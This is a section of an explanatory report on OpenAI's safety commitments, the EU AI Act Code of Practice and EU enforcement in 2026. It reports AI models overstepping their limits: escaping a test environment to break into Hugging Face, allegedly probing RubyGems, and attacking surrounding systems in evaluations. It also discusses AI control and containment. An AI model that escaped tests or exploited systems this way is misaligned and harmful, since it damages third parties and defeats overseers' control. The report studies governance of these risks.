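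By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. In one test of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In another test, it refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to elicit attacks on surrounding systems instead of solutions to a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did.

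According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The episode is good evidence that the framework can require real sacrifices from the company, but weaker evidence that the safeguards were adequate. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak attempts, and OpenAI relied on monitoring and other barriers to stop those. The framework has no pass mark for safeguards, so outsiders could read OpenAI's figures but could not tell how bad they had to be to prevent the release.

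### What OpenAI argued in Paris

OpenAI opened its post for the Paris summit of February 2025 with economic growth. It announced a series of events on the economics of AI and plans for an "Economic Blueprint for Europe", and described how French companies were using its products. Its account of the Bletchley and Seoul promises came near the end.

Altman made a similar case in *Le Monde*, where Business Day reported him writing that "we must allow innovators to innovate, builders to build and developers to develop" for the sake of growth and jobs. In Berlin on 7 February, he warned that European rules would have economic effects and said OpenAI wanted to launch products in Europe as quickly as elsewhere. But he promised that the company would obey the EU AI Act, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI's Altman warns EU regulation may hold Europe back* (2025).

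At the Paris summit, OpenAI said that Europe would not get investment in AI infrastructure until it made its regulation friendlier to innovation, as Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*. This went further than arguing for a lighter law, which a company can do consistently while obeying the current one. An OpenAI executive also described competition between the United States and China as a choice between "democratic AI" and "autocratic AI". That argument makes speed part of the case for safety, since a slower American company might lose to a Chinese one.

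Governments had also become less interested in checking the companies' promises. In an early draft of the summit declaration, they committed to "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final version they only "note" those commitments, and they dropped a reference to the network of safety institutes. As a result, the deadline set in Seoul passed without governments promising to check which companies had met it. Hersey did not attribute the changes to OpenAI.

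Bengio said the summit had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "greater focus and urgency", according to the Axios article *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*. Brian Chen of the research group Data & Society worried that pressure from the United States and elsewhere would weaken the protections in the AI Act.

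Supporters of the new emphasis saw delay as a risk too. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the biggest risk could be missing out on the technology. French President Emmanuel Macron thought having no rules was dangerous, but that Europe could also adopt too many. Altman noticed a "very different energy" from the earlier summits and suggested that people's excitement could encourage them to work out how to make AI safe.

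The case for growth is strongest for everyday uses, such as the drug trials and business software OpenAI described in its post. It is a weaker reason to neglect the Seoul commitments, because they cover only the most advanced models and severe risks. A hospital or small business can adopt AI quickly even if governments check whether a handful of developers keep their safety promises.

### From New Delhi to the White House

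In Paris, a year before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for open-source AI, which others can inspect and adapt, to increase trust and spread the technology's benefits. His idea of democratic AI differed from OpenAI's, which centred on American leadership.

OpenAI put more weight on common rules later that year. In June, at the G7 summit in Evian, France, Altman asked for global standards and democratic control of AI. OpenAI has also called for countries to develop compatible safety frameworks, share findings about risks and coordinate their responses to incidents.

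OpenAI co-founded the Appia Foundation to help turn standards into practice. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software projects, hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will write open specifications that outside assessors can use to check whether models, infrastructure and applications meet international standards. With common criteria, one country's institute could rely more easily on another's results.

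This could fill part of the gap left in Seoul, where each company chose its own measures. But OpenAI is helping to write criteria that others may use to judge it, and its announcement does not commit it to submitting its models to an Appia assessment or delaying a release if a model fails.

OpenAI accepted outside audits more directly in the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord at the White House, as did Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An independent auditor is to assess whether the controls work, and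 a committee of each company's board is to review the auditor's reports.

OpenAI already had a board committee on safety and internal controls, so the auditor is the main addition. In Seoul the companies had promised only to explain what role, if any, outsiders played. An auditor with access to internal records could find problems that a published framework would not reveal. Duball cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' warnings about security months before the Hugging Face attack.

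The accord's signatories agreed that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

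Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it. On the day of the signing, he also promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI. In 2025, he and his wife gave a combined $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times.

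## What signing the EU Code of Practice committed OpenAI to

The White House accord is not backed by law, but the EU's AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, so OpenAI has legal duties there whether or not it signs anything. Each provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", or risks of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

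Independent experts drafted the EU Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before these duties took effect. Companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains how to set up a policy that complies with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models. Its lead drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies and gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model it would cover.

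### What the safety chapter asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's full text. A company begins by writing a safety framework. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and outline the safeguards for each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework.

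Before releasing a model, OpenAI must carry out a full risk assessment. It must identify the risks, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests miss something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It must also run lighter tests at set points throughout the model's life.

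The company explains its decision in a model report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must justify the decision, describe what would undermine that justification, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith.

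As in the Seoul commitments, the company sets its own thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But under the code a regulator can read the evidence and question the reasoning. The public sees much less, because the company only has to publish summaries, and only "as necessary".

Independent evaluators should normally test the model too, and a company that used none must explain why in its report. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, to the model's written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules or, except in exceptional cases, delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms would give outsiders more freedom to publish than a confidential testing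 agreement does, although the company still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

For security, the company must state which kinds of attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, and protect the model's weights until it deletes or publishes them.

Finally, it must report serious incidents. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
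|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report an incident even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

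### How OpenAI signed

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI said it intended to sign the code if the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, approved it. It was the second leading AI company to commit, after France's Mistral AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Board and the Commission later approved the code, and OpenAI is on the Commission's list of signatories.

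Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed the code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign, so it must do the same for all its duties under the Act.

OpenAI paired its announcement with a campaign for AI infrastructure in Europe. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it offered to help build data centres, bring ChatGPT to more schools, work with governments and raise funds for start-ups. It continued the argument it had made around the Paris summit, complaining that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe. It also asked the EU to examine how its rules affected the adoption of AI and the supply of energy and training data.

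OpenAI said that signing reinforced safety measures it had already pioneered, much as it had said of the Seoul commitments. That is largely true of its framework and system cards. But signing also committed OpenAI to giving a regulator unredacted reports and reporting incidents within days, which its earlier public pledges did not require.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) on 28 May. It is the public summary of the safety framework that the EU Code requires, and it also serves as the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own set of rules, some of which go beyond the law. OpenAI's subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for following the EU Code, and the subsidiary's board oversees the risks.

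OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It describes three tiers for each of these risks except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release protects against influence operations better than testing them before release.

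That may be true, but it does not satisfy the code's requirement for measurable tiers. The code allows other criteria only for risks outside its list of specified risks, and harmful manipulation is on that list. The version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more detail. If it does not, OpenAI appears to fall short of the code on this point.

The highest cyber tier in the published framework, Tier 3, has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI says its Astra model has reached Critical. The code requires at least one tier above the model's current level, so OpenAI would need to add a tier for Astra.

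OpenAI also describes a narrower scope for its framework than the code sets out. The code calls for risk management throughout a model's life, including development before release. OpenAI applies its framework to released models and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from the model getting around oversight. The code also makes independent evaluation the normal practice, while OpenAI says it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

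### The proposal to California

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter might shape expectations for advanced AI worldwide. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as meeting state requirements if it had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI could have qualified either way, since it had signed the code and had a testing agreement with the US institute.

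The proposal would have spared companies from proving the same things to several governments. But a company that signs the code has only promised to follow it, and California could have ended up accepting a voluntary arrangement in place of its own law. Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act that September, and OpenAI has to comply with it separately.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2025 the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The code sets the deadlines in days.

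OpenAI had to apply these rules in July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Officials quoted by Foo in a Reuters report of 31 July, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, said OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public. They did not say how quickly OpenAI contacted them, so their account does not show whether it met the code's five-day deadline.

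By contrast, OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. The spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

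OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, there may have been no serious incident to report. But the code also covers reasonable suspicion, so OpenAI may have had to report even without confirming the researchers' claim. That depends on how strong the evidence was and how serious any breach would have been, and the Act does not clearly define how serious a breach must be.

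OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum. Euractiv suggested the company might be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident appeared to be the most serious of those known. On that reading, the AI Office would learn about less serious failures from researchers or journalists, possibly months later. In mid-September OpenAI announced a new internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster, and disclosed further cases.

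### The Commission's response

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, said a company can face a fine just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking a model evaluation. The AI Office also opened a secure whistleblower channel through which OpenAI's staff could report violations the company had not disclosed.

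The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The Commission did not name the recipients (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026), so it is unclear whether OpenAI was among them.

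On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies test their models in environments the models cannot escape.

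Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a violation.

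Some critics worry about how the AI Office will use its limited resources. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that enforcement should not be "headline-driven". She wanted the office to examine risks to fundamental rights as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. The safety chapter's lead drafters had already urged the Commission in 2025 to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to make its recruitment more like that of the UK institute. The institute pays technical staff unusually well for government work.

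A fine could also provoke a political response from the US. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs.

### Whether the Act covers internal tests

OpenAI's main legal defence may be that its models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent had been put into service.

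According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report, an unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase". But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

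The Commission has a stronger argument for requiring a report of the attack than for punishing the mistakes that allowed it. A duty to report can begin when an escaped model causes harm. The containment decisions came earlier, during the phase the official said the Commission would leave alone. If those decisions become subject to the Act only after an escape, a company cannot know in advance whether the law covers a particular test.

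The EU Code gives the Commission some support, because OpenAI signed a text that calls for risk management during development, before release. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act beyond the limits lawmakers set. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents might not be.

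The Commission could avoid part of this dispute by focusing on models OpenAI had already released. Under the code, a company must update its report on a released model if a serious incident involving a similar model undermines the case that the released model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office could therefore ask whether the attack revealed dangers in models Europeans were already using, and whether OpenAI reassessed those models.
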